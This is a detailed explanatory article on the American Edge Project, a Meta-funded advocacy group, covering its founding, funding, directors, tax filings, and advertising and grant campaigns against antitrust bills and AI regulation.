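# The American Edge Project and its campaign against technology regulation

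## Who runs the American Edge Project and who pays for it

The American Edge Project (AEP) is a US advocacy group that campaigns against new regulation of American technology companies. Facebook, renamed Meta in late 2021, led the effort to create it and gave it its first $4 million. AEP argues that rules that hold back American firms give China an advantage. It first used this argument against antitrust bills in Congress and now uses it against the regulation of artificial intelligence. Doug Kelly, who previously worked on political campaigns and at the charity Make-A-Wish, has been its chief executive since September 2021. AEP's website describes the group as a coalition, but critics call it a proxy for one company, a dispute that its tax returns partly settle.

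### Founding and legal form

Sources date AEP's founding to either December 2019, when it was incorporated in Virginia, or May 2020, when the public first heard of it through The Washington Post's *Facebook is quietly helping to set up a new pro-tech advocacy group*. People familiar with the project told the Post that Facebook was the main force behind it, though some said it was not the only one. Facebook confirmed that it was "leading an effort to start this coalition" and said AEP was one of many coalitions it supported.

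At the time, the Federal Trade Commission and many state attorneys general were investigating Facebook over competition, and the House was examining whether antitrust law could restrain companies of its size. Facebook had also paid $5 billion to settle federal allegations that it had deceived its users. It had spent $16.7 million on federal lobbying in 2019, but a person familiar with AEP's formation said "Facebook can't be the messenger," explaining that people would believe the argument less if it came from the company.

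That remark comes from *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation*, a Washington Post investigation of May 2022. Its anonymous sources said that Facebook planned AEP ahead of the 2020 election season because it expected candidates to run against Big Tech. Facebook wanted a network of partner organisations that could explain how antitrust laws might hurt the public, especially vulnerable minorities. One source said the Washington office also hoped to align Facebook with the Trump White House's growing suspicion of China. A few executives worried that this would look hypocritical, since Facebook was running its own cheerful advertisements in favour of updated internet rules. The account of these motives rests on unnamed sources, but Facebook confirmed in 2020 that it had played a leading role in founding AEP.

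AEP is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation under the US tax code. It may lobby and advertise, provided it works primarily towards its stated public purpose, which is to promote the benefits of American technology. Donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax, but AEP does not have to name them publicly. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had helped to launch another 501(c)(4), the immigration-reform group FWD.us, in 2013.

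The public can read most of AEP's annual tax return, Form 990, including its income, spending, officers and grants, but not the donors' names in Schedule B, the attachment that covers large contributions. In the copy of AEP's first return published by the nonprofit-data site Siviq, every contributor field contains the word "RESTRICTED". Companies must report their own federal lobbying but not what they give to a group like AEP. A company can therefore donate any amount to AEP without being named in a public record.

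AEP's returns also reach the tax authorities more than ten months after its fiscal year ends on 31 October. The return for the year to October 2021 arrived in September 2022, and CNBC reported its contents in May 2023. By then, most of the antitrust bills AEP had opposed had failed without a floor vote.

AEP has a sister organisation, the American Edge Foundation, a 501(c)(3) charity whose stated purpose is research and public education. Siviq's *American Edge Foundation* shows no revenue or spending by the foundation between its creation in April 2020 and the end of that October.

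### The chief executive, the directors and the coalition

AEP had no chief executive for its first 21 months. Its first tax return listed no employees, only three unpaid directors and a treasurer, each working about an hour a week. The treasurer, Amy Gilbert, is the majority shareholder of the accounting firm that AEP hired to keep its books. An outside contractor helped with management, and political consultants from both parties advised on the campaign, including John Ashbrook, a former aide to the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell, and Jim Papa, a former aide to President Obama.

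Kelly started on 7 September 2021, according to Cause IQ's *American Edge*. *Facebook-backed tech advocacy group finds its CEO in Columbus* (2021), a notice published that December, named him as the group's first chief executive. According to his official biography, he spent 20 years in senior political posts and worked on presidential, gubernatorial and other statewide campaigns. He then ran Make-A-Wish Ohio, Kentucky & Indiana, the charity's largest chapter, and founded a consulting firm, Big Change Strategies. The biography says he grew up in a small Michigan town that lost 43 percent of its factory jobs within twenty years, and that he took the American Edge job because he believed lawmakers were about to repeat with technology the mistakes that had caused those losses.

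Kelly's first reported pay was $85,545, evidently for part of a year. The fiscal 2023 return lists $280,500, according to Intellispect, and the fiscal 2024 return lists $309,375, according to Lucido Data. In fiscal 2025 he received about $294,000. AEP, which Kelly runs, has a very large budget but had only one employee as of fiscal 2023, and outside firms do most of the work.

Legal control belongs to the directors, who have been the same three people since the beginning:

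- Bradley Smith, the president, is a law professor and a former Republican member of the Federal Election Commission, which he chaired in 2004. He founded the Institute for Free Speech and is one of the country's best-known opponents of campaign finance regulation.
- Chris Carney, the secretary, is a former Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania. Before his election he worked on counterterrorism at the Pentagon and taught political science at Penn State.
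- Susana Martinez was the Republican governor of New Mexico and chaired the Republican Governors Association from 2015 to 2016.

Smith seems to matter most of the three. The Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*, a critical report by a watchdog that studies technology companies' influence, notes that only his name appears on the incorporation documents. The directors, who were previously unpaid, each received $55,000 in fiscal 2023 and $60,000 in each of the next two years for a reported three hours a week. The higher salary works out to roughly $385 an hour.

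Kelly, Smith, Carney, Martinez and Gilbert all appear to still hold their posts. Grantable's *American Edge*, a profile built from the tax filings, lists them on the fiscal 2025 return, which the tax authorities received on 10 September 2026. That return covers the year to October 2025, so a later departure would not appear on it.

AEP has assembled three advisory boards around this small core, each originally with two co-chairs. Two former senators, the Republican Saxby Chambliss and the Democrat Kent Conrad, led the economic board. AEP's announcement *Former Lawmakers Set to Lead Effort to Keep Internet Open, Accessible* named two other former members of Congress, the Republican Greg Walden and the Democrat Heidi Heitkamp, to lead the board for an open and accessible internet. The first co-chairs of the national security board were Frances Townsend, who was George W. Bush's homeland security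 adviser, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO commander. Stavridis's profile disappeared from the website in the summer of 2021, and Heitkamp's name was gone by May 2023. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has since joined the security board.

The Tech Transparency Project counted 24 member organisations in AEP's coalition in late 2021, including minority chambers of commerce, small-business associations, conservative think tanks and the technology trade association NetChoice. Some of them receive grants from AEP. AEP's website also listed Facebook as a member.

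None of these organisations governs AEP. In its first return, the group said that it had no members, that no one else could elect its directors and that the board's decisions didn't need outside approval, so neither the coalition partners nor Facebook had a vote. Any hold Facebook has over AEP comes from money and personal ties, not from AEP's legal structure.

### Income and spending

AEP took in $167.6 million and spent $163.7 million in its first six fiscal years. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from Grantable's compilation of AEP's Forms 990. They match the copies of the 2020, 2023 and 2024 returns that Siviq, Intellispect and Lucido Data publish.

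| Fiscal year (to 31 October) | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0 | 2.7 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2021 | 34.0 | 21.6 | +12.4 | 13.7 |
| 2022 | 47.5 | 46.8 | +0.7 | 14.9 |
| 2023 | 31.9 | 30.4 | +1.5 | 16.0 |
| 2024 | 24.1 | 34.0 | −9.8 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 26.1 | 28.2 | −2.1 | 4.1 |
| Total | 167.6 | 163.7 | +4.0 | |

AEP's income peaked in fiscal 2022, the year a major antitrust bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee, then fell by almost half in two years. AEP kept spending at a high rate, which reduced its reserves from $16.0 million to $4.1 million, enough for less than eight weeks of spending at the 2025 level. It therefore depends on new gifts every year, and any donor who supplies most of them could close it by stopping.

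### How much of the money is Meta's

The evidence is very good for the first $4 million, fairly good for the next $34 million and thin for everything after that.

AEP's entire income in fiscal 2020 was one $4 million gift, almost certainly from Facebook, though the tax return does not name the giver. Tech Transparency Project inferred that Facebook was the sole funder because there was only one gift and Facebook had publicly confirmed that it was contributing. The Post, using tax records the watchdog had obtained, also reported that Facebook alone had founded the group. Kelly has acknowledged "a seed grant" from Meta, and a person who works with AEP told CNBC that the whole $4 million came from Facebook.

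The fiscal 2021 return lists two gifts, one of $34 million and one of $25,000, again without naming the donors. CNBC's source, a single anonymous person with apparent knowledge of the group's finances, said the $34 million also came from Facebook. Meta declined to comment and referred CNBC to AEP, where Kelly responded with a statement about threats to America's technological edge. Neither Meta nor Kelly denied that Facebook gave the money in the comments CNBC published.

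AEP received about $129.4 million in contributions from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2025, more than three-quarters of all the money it has ever raised. The donors are not public, and the annual totals do not show how many gifts there were. But contributions came to exactly $47.5 million in 2022 and, after subtracting investment income, exactly $24.0 million in 2024 and $26.0 million in 2025. Many small donors would be unlikely to produce such round totals, while one donor or a few very large ones easily could. Meta still names AEP in a published list of third-party groups it worked with in 2025, but gives no amounts and says that such work is not an endorsement of a group's positions. It is reasonable to suspect that Meta has remained the main funder, but nobody has shown it.

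Kelly disputes that AEP has only one funder. He told the Post in 2022 that it had secured others since the seed grant and expected to add more. AEP's return for the year to October 2021 gives this very little support. If CNBC's source is right, everyone other than Facebook had by then contributed $25,000 out of $38 million, less than a tenth of one percent. Kelly may have meant later donors, since he was speaking halfway through fiscal 2022, when AEP raised more than in any other year. He could settle the question by naming them, which the law allows but does not require.

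The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the secrecy from the start. In *Reeling From Controversy, Facebook Launches Faceless Lobbying Group to Influence Congress, Regulators* (2020), its president, Robert Weissman, said it was no surprise that a company with Facebook's reputation wanted "to go faceless". A month later Public Citizen (2020) published a letter urging Zuckerberg to shut AEP down, arguing that Facebook already had ample ways to make its views known in Washington.

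AEP and Meta say they have hidden nothing. Kelly said AEP had displayed Facebook's name prominently on its website since launch, and he compared this favourably with the Post, which does not print Amazon's name on its front page although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the paper. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had "been clear about our support" for AEP's work. Both statements are accurate but incomplete. The website presented Facebook as one affiliate among many, so visitors could not tell from it who paid, and the Post found that none of AEP's advertising campaigns mentioned the company. Kelly's comparison also undermines his argument, because the Post discloses Bezos's ownership in its articles about Amazon, where readers need to know it.

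Tech Transparency Project, one of AEP's critics, names several of its own backers, including Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, founded by George Soros. Its parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, does not publish a full list of its donors. Michelle Kuppersmith, the parent's executive director, said it would be "incredibly rare" for a nonprofit that solicits gifts from the public to do so. That is a fair defence, and AEP could make part of the same argument. But it applies less well to AEP, which reported only three gifts in its first two years.

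## The case that American rules help China, and what the group asks of lawmakers

AEP argues that American rules help China because Congress can bind American companies but has little power over Chinese ones. Kelly makes this argument most fully in a letter to newly elected members of Congress, which opens AEP's *2023 Toolkit* (2023), a briefing booklet for lawmakers.

### The argument step by step

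AEP claims that the country with the best technology will be the richest and the best defended. Kelly's slogan is "It matters which country builds the future." American technology companies help protect government and business networks from attack, and the armed forces depend on commercial technology, so AEP argues that weakening those companies would weaken the military too. Kelly says short-sighted policies handed manufacturing to China, and he warns that "the same story is unfolding with U.S. technology."

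AEP describes China as close behind the United States, with the state's money and power on its side. The toolkit cites a Boston Consulting Group finding that nine of the world's top 20 technology companies are based in China. It also cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, which judged that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. AEP adds that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs Americans $500 billion a year.

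The claim that matters most to lawmakers is that domestic rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones. AEP said the antitrust bills would cost the economy up to $319 billion, and that small and medium-sized retailers would lose $500 billion in sales over roughly five years. Both figures come from interested sources. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Meta, published the first. The second comes from Data Catalyst, which also published a white paper that AEP calls its own.

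Finally, AEP argues that technology carries the values of its makers. AEP wrote in the toolkit that if China dominates advanced technologies, it can "impose its own totalitarian values on the way the world ...". In 2023 this argument was mostly about the internet and technical standards. AI models have since made it more concrete, because anyone can ask a Chinese model about the Tiananmen Square massacre and see what it leaves out.

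AEP's argument can hold even for rules that protect American consumers. Such a rule could still do more harm than good if it made the country lose its lead over an authoritarian rival, and a lost lead may be hard to regain. Many supporters of regulation accept that AI matters to national power and that China is a serious competitor. They disagree with AEP mainly about how much regulation would slow American companies, which depends on the specific rule. AEP rarely discusses specific rules in detail, although it came closest in its campaign against the antitrust bills.

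### The antitrust bills

On 11 June 2021 David Cicilline, a Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Republican, announced five House bills on competition in digital markets. A sixth followed later that month, and the House Judiciary Committee approved all six, according to ITIF's *The House's Antitrust Legislative Package* (2021). The most ambitious bills would have limited acquisitions by the largest platforms, required them to let users move their data to rivals, and barred them from owning businesses that created a conflict of interest with the platform. The sponsors said they wanted to help start-ups compete with the largest platforms.

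The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) became the main target. It would have stopped a dominant platform from favouring its own products over those of other businesses on the platform, or from discriminating between similar business users. Amazon, for example, could not have ranked its own goods above those of independent sellers on its site. CSIS's *Breaking Down the Arguments for and against U.S. Antitrust Legislation* explains that the House version banned such conduct outright, while the Senate version required evidence that the conduct would materially harm competition.

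AEP's economic advisers, the former senators Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad, attacked the House package in The Washington Times (2021) that July. They argued that it would help China in several ways:

- Most foreign technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, would escape the new rules.
- American companies would have to share Americans' data with foreign firms.
- Enterprises owned or directed by foreign states could sue American companies.
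- The largest American companies could no longer bid for many start-ups, which would leave more of them for Chinese buyers.
- Foreign competitors could go on combining platforms and products under one roof, while American ones could not.
- The American companies that invest most in augmented and virtual reality would have to stand aside.

The bills did leave out most Chinese companies, but they did so by setting thresholds for size and American users, not by exempting foreigners. The worry about start-ups rested on the $9.9 billion that Chinese investors spent in 2015, three years before Congress tightened the screening of foreign investors. The point about virtual reality is the most revealing, because Facebook owned the headset maker Oculus and was one of the biggest investors in the field. Three months after the article appeared, Facebook renamed itself Meta to advertise its ambitions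 there. The article identified Chambliss and Conrad as AEP advisers but did not mention Facebook.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved its version of AICOA 16 to 6 in early 2022, but neither chamber held a floor vote on it. Two less contentious bills from the House package, on merger filing fees and on where states can bring antitrust suits, became law that December. AEP was not solely responsible for stopping the rest. Klyman pointed out in *US tech giants are playing up the China threat* that the technology companies were making the same case themselves.

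Lawmakers reintroduced AICOA in 2023 and again in June 2026. The latest version would cover Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026), which opposes the bill.

### From antitrust to AI

The two campaigns overlapped. In early 2024 the American Edge Project complained that, just as China was making "rapid gains", the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were discussing which of them should investigate American AI companies.

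That year AEP also gave the public a template letter to send to lawmakers. The letter warned that China was extending its lead in AI patent filings and asked lawmakers to consider the "unintended consequences of anti-innovation legislation". Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* noted that the accompanying advertisements did not specify which legislation AEP opposed. When asked for comment, Kelly described the Chinese threat but did not name a bill either.

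AEP's 2024 report on AI was more specific about what the group wanted, but not about which laws it feared. According to Florida Politics, AEP described a thriving American industry, with about 900 new companies in 2023 and a 621 percent rise in companies seeking AI patents between 2018 and 2022. But it warned that China led the world in AI research publications and patents, and that heavy regulation had held Europe back. Kelly blamed the danger to American leadership on Chinese spending and "mounting regulatory headwinds."

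Chambliss and Conrad promoted a broader AEP policy paper in *A playbook for winning the tech race against China*, published in the Washington Examiner. They objected to AI proposals in Washington for restrictions on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and for "stringent oversight bodies".

The AEP report that Fox News covered is also about open models. AEP calls China's open-source AI a "Trojan horse" for the values of the Chinese Communist Party. AEP argues that China gives away capable models at little or no cost, other countries build their banks, factories and communications on them, and Chinese censorship comes with the software. It likens this to how Huawei won much of the world market for 5G equipment through low prices and quick deployment. It notes that Alibaba Cloud alone had released more than 100 open models in 29 languages, and it compares Chinese and American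 models' answers on sensitive subjects.

In the antitrust fight, AEP warned that Chinese companies would gain if Congress weakened American ones. The open-source report adds that the United States could have the best models and still lose if they are closed or expensive and the rest of the world adopts free Chinese ones. In that case, restrictions on American open models would do more harm than most other rules, because they would leave China without a rival in that market.

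The Lexington Institute's *Race For The Future*, a think-tank paper from early 2025, makes much the same case at greater length. It recommends "light-touch" regulation and leadership in both open and closed models, and criticises expansive antitrust laws and the European Union's Digital Markets Act. It also argues that large American platform companies are best placed to drive AI development because they can afford the chips, data and energy.

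It is unclear whether AEP paid for the paper. The online version credits no sponsor, although it cites an AEP survey. The 2023 toolkit lists two earlier Lexington papers as produced "in partnership" with AEP. In *New York is leading the way in securing America’s technological edge*, Kelly (2025) later wrote that a recent Lexington study had "officially sounded the alarm" about China. He did not mention that AEP and the institute had been partners, which readers needed to know to judge the study's independence.

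The figure of $1.4 trillion in Chinese spending recurs throughout this material, but what it covers changes. Kelly told Transformer that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader. In the 2024 report, AEP presented the same sum as state investment in AI supremacy. The Lexington Institute doubles it to $2.8 trillion, with half going to AI, semiconductors and other strategic technologies between 2020 and 2025 and half to AI alone by 2030. Spending on technology in general is not the same as spending on AI, yet AEP relies on this figure more than any other to show how much the Chinese state is doing.

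### What AEP wants from government

AEP's demands have been fairly stable since 2024:

- Lawmakers should avoid burdensome AI regulation, strict new oversight bodies and limits on open-source models.
- Antitrust regulators should act only on clear evidence that consumers have suffered harm, and merger guidelines should not be too strict.
- The government should invest in chips, infrastructure and talent so that the United States leads in both open and closed models.
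- Washington should avoid "unilateral restrictions on exporting and access to U.S. AI systems".
- Trade officials should again defend the free flow of data across borders, after the Biden administration withdrew its support for such rules at the World Trade Organization.
- American officials should not copy European technology regulation, which the American Edge Project says would undercut innovation at home.
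- The country needs more data centres, more energy to run them and more skilled workers, the priorities Kelly gave in Talk 107.3's *AI Race Heats Up* (2026), a radio station's summary of his views.

AEP wants a good deal of public spending and an active trade policy. It objects to government action mainly when that action restricts what American technology companies may build, buy or sell.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave AEP much of what it had asked for. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* quotes Kelly calling the plan "a giant leap forward" and praising its attention to innovation, infrastructure, talent and global reach. The plan also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Kelly did not mention that proposal in his published remarks, so his praise is weak evidence of his views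 on state laws.

### Positions on particular AI laws

AEP has been much vaguer about particular AI laws. Kelly came closest to opposing a state bill in his New York article of April 2025, where he complained that the state's policymakers had introduced 110 AI-related regulatory bills that year, more than any other state. He wrote that such rules "might be well-intentioned" but could slow innovation and send founders elsewhere. He named none of the bills. He may well have had in mind the RAISE Act, which was then before the legislature and imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, but he took no specific position on it.

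It is unclear whether AEP took a position on the RAISE Act or its two Californian counterparts, SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. California enacted SB 53, a narrower law focused on transparency, in 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act the same year. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) describes these two laws as the country's strictest safety restrictions on AI developers. Chambliss and Conrad's complaint about oversight bodies and open-source restrictions resembles some objections to SB 1047, but they were writing about policymakers in Washington.

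AEP's view of federal preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by federal law, is also uncertain. Congress and the White House have made several attempts at it:

- In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which favours AI safeguards, warned that it would curb laws like SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and House leaders were considering another attempt by November, according to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.
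- In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It told officials to draft recommendations for a uniform federal policy, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* explains, and the White House published a framework the following March.
- In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

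AEP does not appear to have endorsed or opposed any of these by name. The Talk 107.3 summary, published in March 2026, the same week as the White House framework, comes closest to stating a position. According to the station, Kelly warned against regulating too fast and pointed to the early internet, which grew under light rules. The station added that federal standards could provide guardrails while states concentrated on infrastructure and workforce development. That division of labour would suit preemption well, but the wording is the station's, and it leaves open whether Congress should cancel laws that states have already passed.

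AEP also did not sign a prominent letter on the subject, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). In it, more than 40 organisations told Congress on 28 January 2026 that they supported temporary preemption. They argued, much as AEP might have, that differing state rules threatened national security and put the country at a disadvantage against its competitors. NetChoice, which belonged to AEP's coalition in 2021, signed the letter, but coalition members do not speak for AEP. The group may have declined to sign, or nobody may have asked it.

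By not naming bills, AEP can tell voters that "anti-innovation" laws help China without having to show how a particular requirement, such as publishing a safety plan, would slow an American developer.

### How the demands fit Meta's interests

AEP's general demands are clear enough to compare with what Meta, its founding donor, stands to gain. Meta also has its own positions on AI legislation, but these cannot be treated as AEP's.

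AEP's position matches Meta's interests most closely on open models. When AEP turned to AI, Meta made Llama, the best-known American family of open models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly sold access to closed ones. Transformer reported that Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, had warned governments that regulation could stifle innovation, and that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed regulating foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other AI products run on. An industry group with no tie to Meta would have had less reason to give open models such a prominent place. AEP's preferred phrase, leadership in both open and closed models, is also consistent with Meta releasing its models either way.

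The export demand serves the same interest. A company that sells a closed model can refuse customers in certain countries, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't control where the copies go. Strict export limits on AI models could therefore end open publication. The Lexington Institute opposes broad controls on models, which Meta makes, but would accept narrow controls on advanced chips, which Meta buys and does not sell.

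AICOA would cover Meta, and the Federal Trade Commission spent years trying to make the company sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Looser merger rules and a higher burden of proof for regulators would therefore help it. Resistance to European regulation would also help, since the Digital Markets Act applies to Meta. The group's call for data centres and energy suits Meta's interests too. When Meta's Joel Kaplan welcomed the AI Action Plan, he said the company was investing hundreds of billions of dollars in American infrastructure.

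Most of these policies would also help Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and many people with no stake in Meta, including some academic researchers, favour open models. The overlap therefore does not prove that Meta writes AEP's agenda. Still, it is hard to find an AEP demand that would hurt Meta, apart from the unspecified federal standards that Kelly seems willing to accept.

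## How the campaign spends its money, and the charge that it is a front

AEP spends almost all of its money on outside political consultants, who plan its campaigns and buy its advertising. Of the $30.4 million it spent in fiscal 2023, it recorded $28.8 million as miscellaneous fees for services and nothing as advertising, according to Intellispect. The consultants' fees evidently include the cost of airtime, so the tax returns don't show how much AEP spends on advertisements, and watchdogs and journalists have had to estimate it.

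### The antitrust advertisements

AEP's first advertisement, in August 2020, was a cheerful spot about technology keeping Americans connected during the pandemic, and it did not mention policy. The tone of the ads changed after the House Judiciary Committee approved its antitrust bills in June 2021.

On 16 August 2021 AEP launched an advertisement called "Who Will Lead?", in which it warned that "some Washington politicians" supported policies that would make America's most innovative companies fall behind. It showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia and asked whether America or someone else would lead the future. AEP bought national airtime for the ad during political programmes, including MSNBC's *PoliticsNation*. The tracking firm iSpot.tv put the cost at about $1 million and counted 260 million impressions in under six weeks. An impression is one showing to one viewer,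 so the same person can account for dozens.

AEP also showed edited versions on Facebook to the constituents of particular members of Congress, and a campaign that began that November also targeted individual members. The Tech Transparency Project, which collected these details, objected that nothing suggests regulating Facebook would help North Korea in the world market. The objection is fair, since only China, of the four countries shown, has technology companies that compete with the largest American ones worldwide.

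In spring 2022 AEP adapted the message to the war in Ukraine and had former national security officials warn that regulation might give Russia and China a technological edge. Other television ads featured small-business owners from Arizona and Mississippi.

Several organisations have estimated what AEP's advertising cost:

| Advertising | Period | Amount | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 2021 | Almost $3 million | Tech Transparency Project, from iSpot.tv data |
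| Washington newsletters | February to October 2021 | $935,000 | Tech Transparency Project, from sponsorships it saw and weekly rates quoted by sales teams |
| Facebook | August 2020 to 10 December 2021 | $786,508 | Tech Transparency Project, from Facebook's advertising records |
| YouTube, declared as political | August 2020 to 10 December 2021 | At least $68,600 | Tech Transparency Project |
| YouTube, apparently undeclared | To December 2021 | About $325,000 | Tech Transparency Project, estimated from view counts |
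| Television and digital | 2021 | Over $5 million | CNBC, from the tracking firm AdImpact |
| Television | 2022 | Over $10 million | CNBC, from AdImpact |
| Facebook | To May 2022 | Nearly $2 million | The Washington Post, from Facebook's advertising database |
| Facebook, on AI | February to June 2024 | $150,000 to $190,000 | Transformer, from Meta's Ad Library |

The Tech Transparency Project's total for 2021 was over $5.4 million, but the sums it explains come to about $5.1 million, and some of the Facebook money dates from 2020. The weakest part of the total is the estimate of undeclared YouTube spending. AEP declared $18,600 for one video with 137,000 views, or about 13.6 cents a view. The watchdog took four other videos whose high view counts suggested paid promotion, subtracted 1,000 views from each for people who found them on their own, and applied the same rate to the rest. Paid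 promotion is a reasonable guess, since one of the four had 1.2 million views on YouTube but only 68 on Twitter, but the price is extrapolated from a single advertisement.

AdImpact's figure for 2021 is similar, but AEP's tax return gives a much larger one. CNBC found that AEP spent just over $19 million on "media placement and strategic services" in the year to October 2021. That sum includes advice as well as advertising and covers a slightly different twelve months, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the gap is about $14 million. AEP must have paid its consultants a great deal for work other than placing advertisements, or bought many advertisements that the trackers missed, or both. The Tech Transparency Project published its count before the return was public, and its total is best read as a minimum.

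AEP's spending on Facebook also rose quickly. It spent about $787,000 there in the 16 months to December 2021, and the Post's total implies that it spent roughly $1.2 million more in the next five months. Facebook therefore got back some of the money it had given AEP.

### Reaching Congress and its staff

Much of this advertising was meant for a small audience. AEP sponsored newsletters from Axios, Politico and Punchbowl, whose readers include many congressional staff. Politico's marketing department told the Tech Transparency Project that its Morning Tech newsletter reached 82 percent of Senate offices and 43 percent of House offices. The $935,000 estimate is based on quoted rates, and AEP may have negotiated a lower price.

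Congressional aides told the Post anonymously that AEP had bombarded staff working on competition bills, and their partners, with advertisements, including on Facebook and Instagram. Kelly said that AEP advertised in all 50 states. Both could be true, since a national campaign can also concentrate on a few hundred people in Washington.

The evidence that AEP targeted particular states is less convincing. The Tech Transparency Project noted that some Facebook advertisements went mainly to users in Texas, California, Florida, Illinois, New York and Washington DC, all of which had passed or were considering laws to curb technology companies. But the five states are among the six most populous, so any large national campaign would reach many people there. Only the advertising in Washington DC clearly suggests political targeting, because its population is small.

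### The consultants

AEP's largest contractor is FP1 Strategies, a firm in Arlington, Virginia. Siviq's *Fp1 Strategies LLC* shows that AEP reported paying it $41.2 million over four annual returns, more than four-fifths of everything the listed nonprofit clients paid the firm. Cavalry, founded by former strategists for Mitch McConnell, received $20.8 million over four returns, according to Siviq's *Cavalry LLC*. Siviq's *Rational 360* puts AEP's payments to a third firm, Rational 360, at $5.0 million. The money was for "field programs", a term that in campaigning usually means organising supporters locally.

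AEP also hires Democrats. It paid Global Strategy Group, a firm founded by three Democratic strategists, $910,000 in fiscal 2021, and the fiscal 2023 return lists $6.3 million for the firm.

The five contractors listed on the fiscal 2023 return together received $43.7 million, $13 million more than AEP spent in total that year. This is probably because the form reports contractors' pay by calendar year, in this case 2022. Most of 2022 fell in AEP's previous fiscal year, when the group spent $46.8 million.

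### The AI advertisements of 2024

By 2024 AEP was using the same methods against AI regulation. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on the company's platforms, and found over 150 AEP advertisements about AI between February and June. Between 6 and 7.5 million people had seen them.

The advertisements repeatedly claimed that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. Some carried siren emojis and the words "URGENT ALERT" or "We need 100 letters TODAY", and one described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation".

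These advertisements were a very small part of AEP's work, costing at most $190,000, or about half of one percent of its $34.0 million in expenses in fiscal 2024. Transformer also found AEP sponsoring Washington newsletters again, including as the "launch partner" for Punchbowl's new technology policy coverage. Two of AEP's directors, Susana Martinez and Bradley Smith, made similar arguments in Newsweek.

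Only part of the rest is traceable. What appears to be the fiscal 2024 return lists payments of $4.1 million to Cavalry, $1.3 million to Rational 360 and $1.2 million to FP1, together less than a fifth of the year's expenses. Global Strategy Group may have received some of the remaining $27 million, since it was one of the best-paid contractors a year earlier.

### Grants to coalition members

AEP gives very little of its money to other organisations. Grantable's figures show grants of about $1.2 million over six years, less than one percent of AEP's spending:

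| Fiscal year | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | $100,000 |
| 2021 | 8 | $277,500 |
| 2022 | 11 | $107,500 |
| 2023 | 18 | $313,500 |
| 2024 | 18 | $247,500 |
| 2025 | 14 | $160,000 |

The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, has received the most overall, $200,000, according to the grants database Impala. Most grants are far smaller. In fiscal 2025 the median was $10,000, and recipients included the Arizona Chamber of Commerce, the Hispanic Heritage Foundation and the Latino Coalition.

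Several early recipients then promoted AEP's message. The Financial Services Innovation Coalition, which works on behalf of underserved communities, received $7,500 in fiscal 2020. Its chief executive wrote an article for AEP's website, and the coalition later asked Congress not to vote on four of the House antitrust bills without serious changes. AEP gave it another $35,000 in fiscal 2024. The Center for Innovation and Free Enterprise, whose parent organisation had received $10,000, devoted half of its tweets in two months of 2021 to AEP's articles and polls.

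A free-market group would probably oppose new antitrust laws anyway, so it would be unfair to assume that $10,000 bought these opinions. The Trade Alliance to Promote Prosperity is a more suspicious case, because it writes mostly about health care and drug prices but regularly promoted AEP's material after receiving $10,000. It and three other recipients also tweeted the same AEP advertisement on 30 September or 1 October 2020, all with the hashtag #Debates2020, which they are unlikely to have done independently.

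The Tech Transparency Project calculated that at least half of AEP's 24 coalition members received money from AEP or Facebook. The National Black Chamber of Commerce received money from both. Facebook listed it as a recipient from 2015 to 2019 and dropped it from the list in 2020, the year AEP gave it $10,000.

Kelly told the Post that the grants paid for projects, such as a Lexington Institute study on technology and national security. Yet AEP's first tax return, as published by Siviq, lists all eight grants, including Lexington's $25,000, as "general support". The study's author, Loren Thompson, said AEP had "modest involvement", which included helping to decide the general content and changing some wording before publication. The study disclosed AEP's funding on its last page, but AEP had some influence over what readers might take for independent research.

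### Opinion articles

Articles in local newspapers cost much less than television and can look more spontaneous. In March 2022 Clayton Stanley, who led an economic development organisation in northeastern Mississippi, defended the technology platforms in the Mississippi Business Journal. He also starred in AEP's national advertisements. Kelly said AEP had not paid Stanley to appear in them, and Stanley may well have been sincere.

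The Post found that some organisations with AEP grants criticised technology regulation in regional newspapers without disclosing the money. The leader of the National Black Chamber of Commerce, for example, wrote in the Las Vegas Sun during Black History Month that black-owned businesses needed technology platforms to get through the pandemic. His argument was reasonable, since many small firms depended on online sales and advertising at the time. But readers could not take his group's AEP funding into account if the article left it out.

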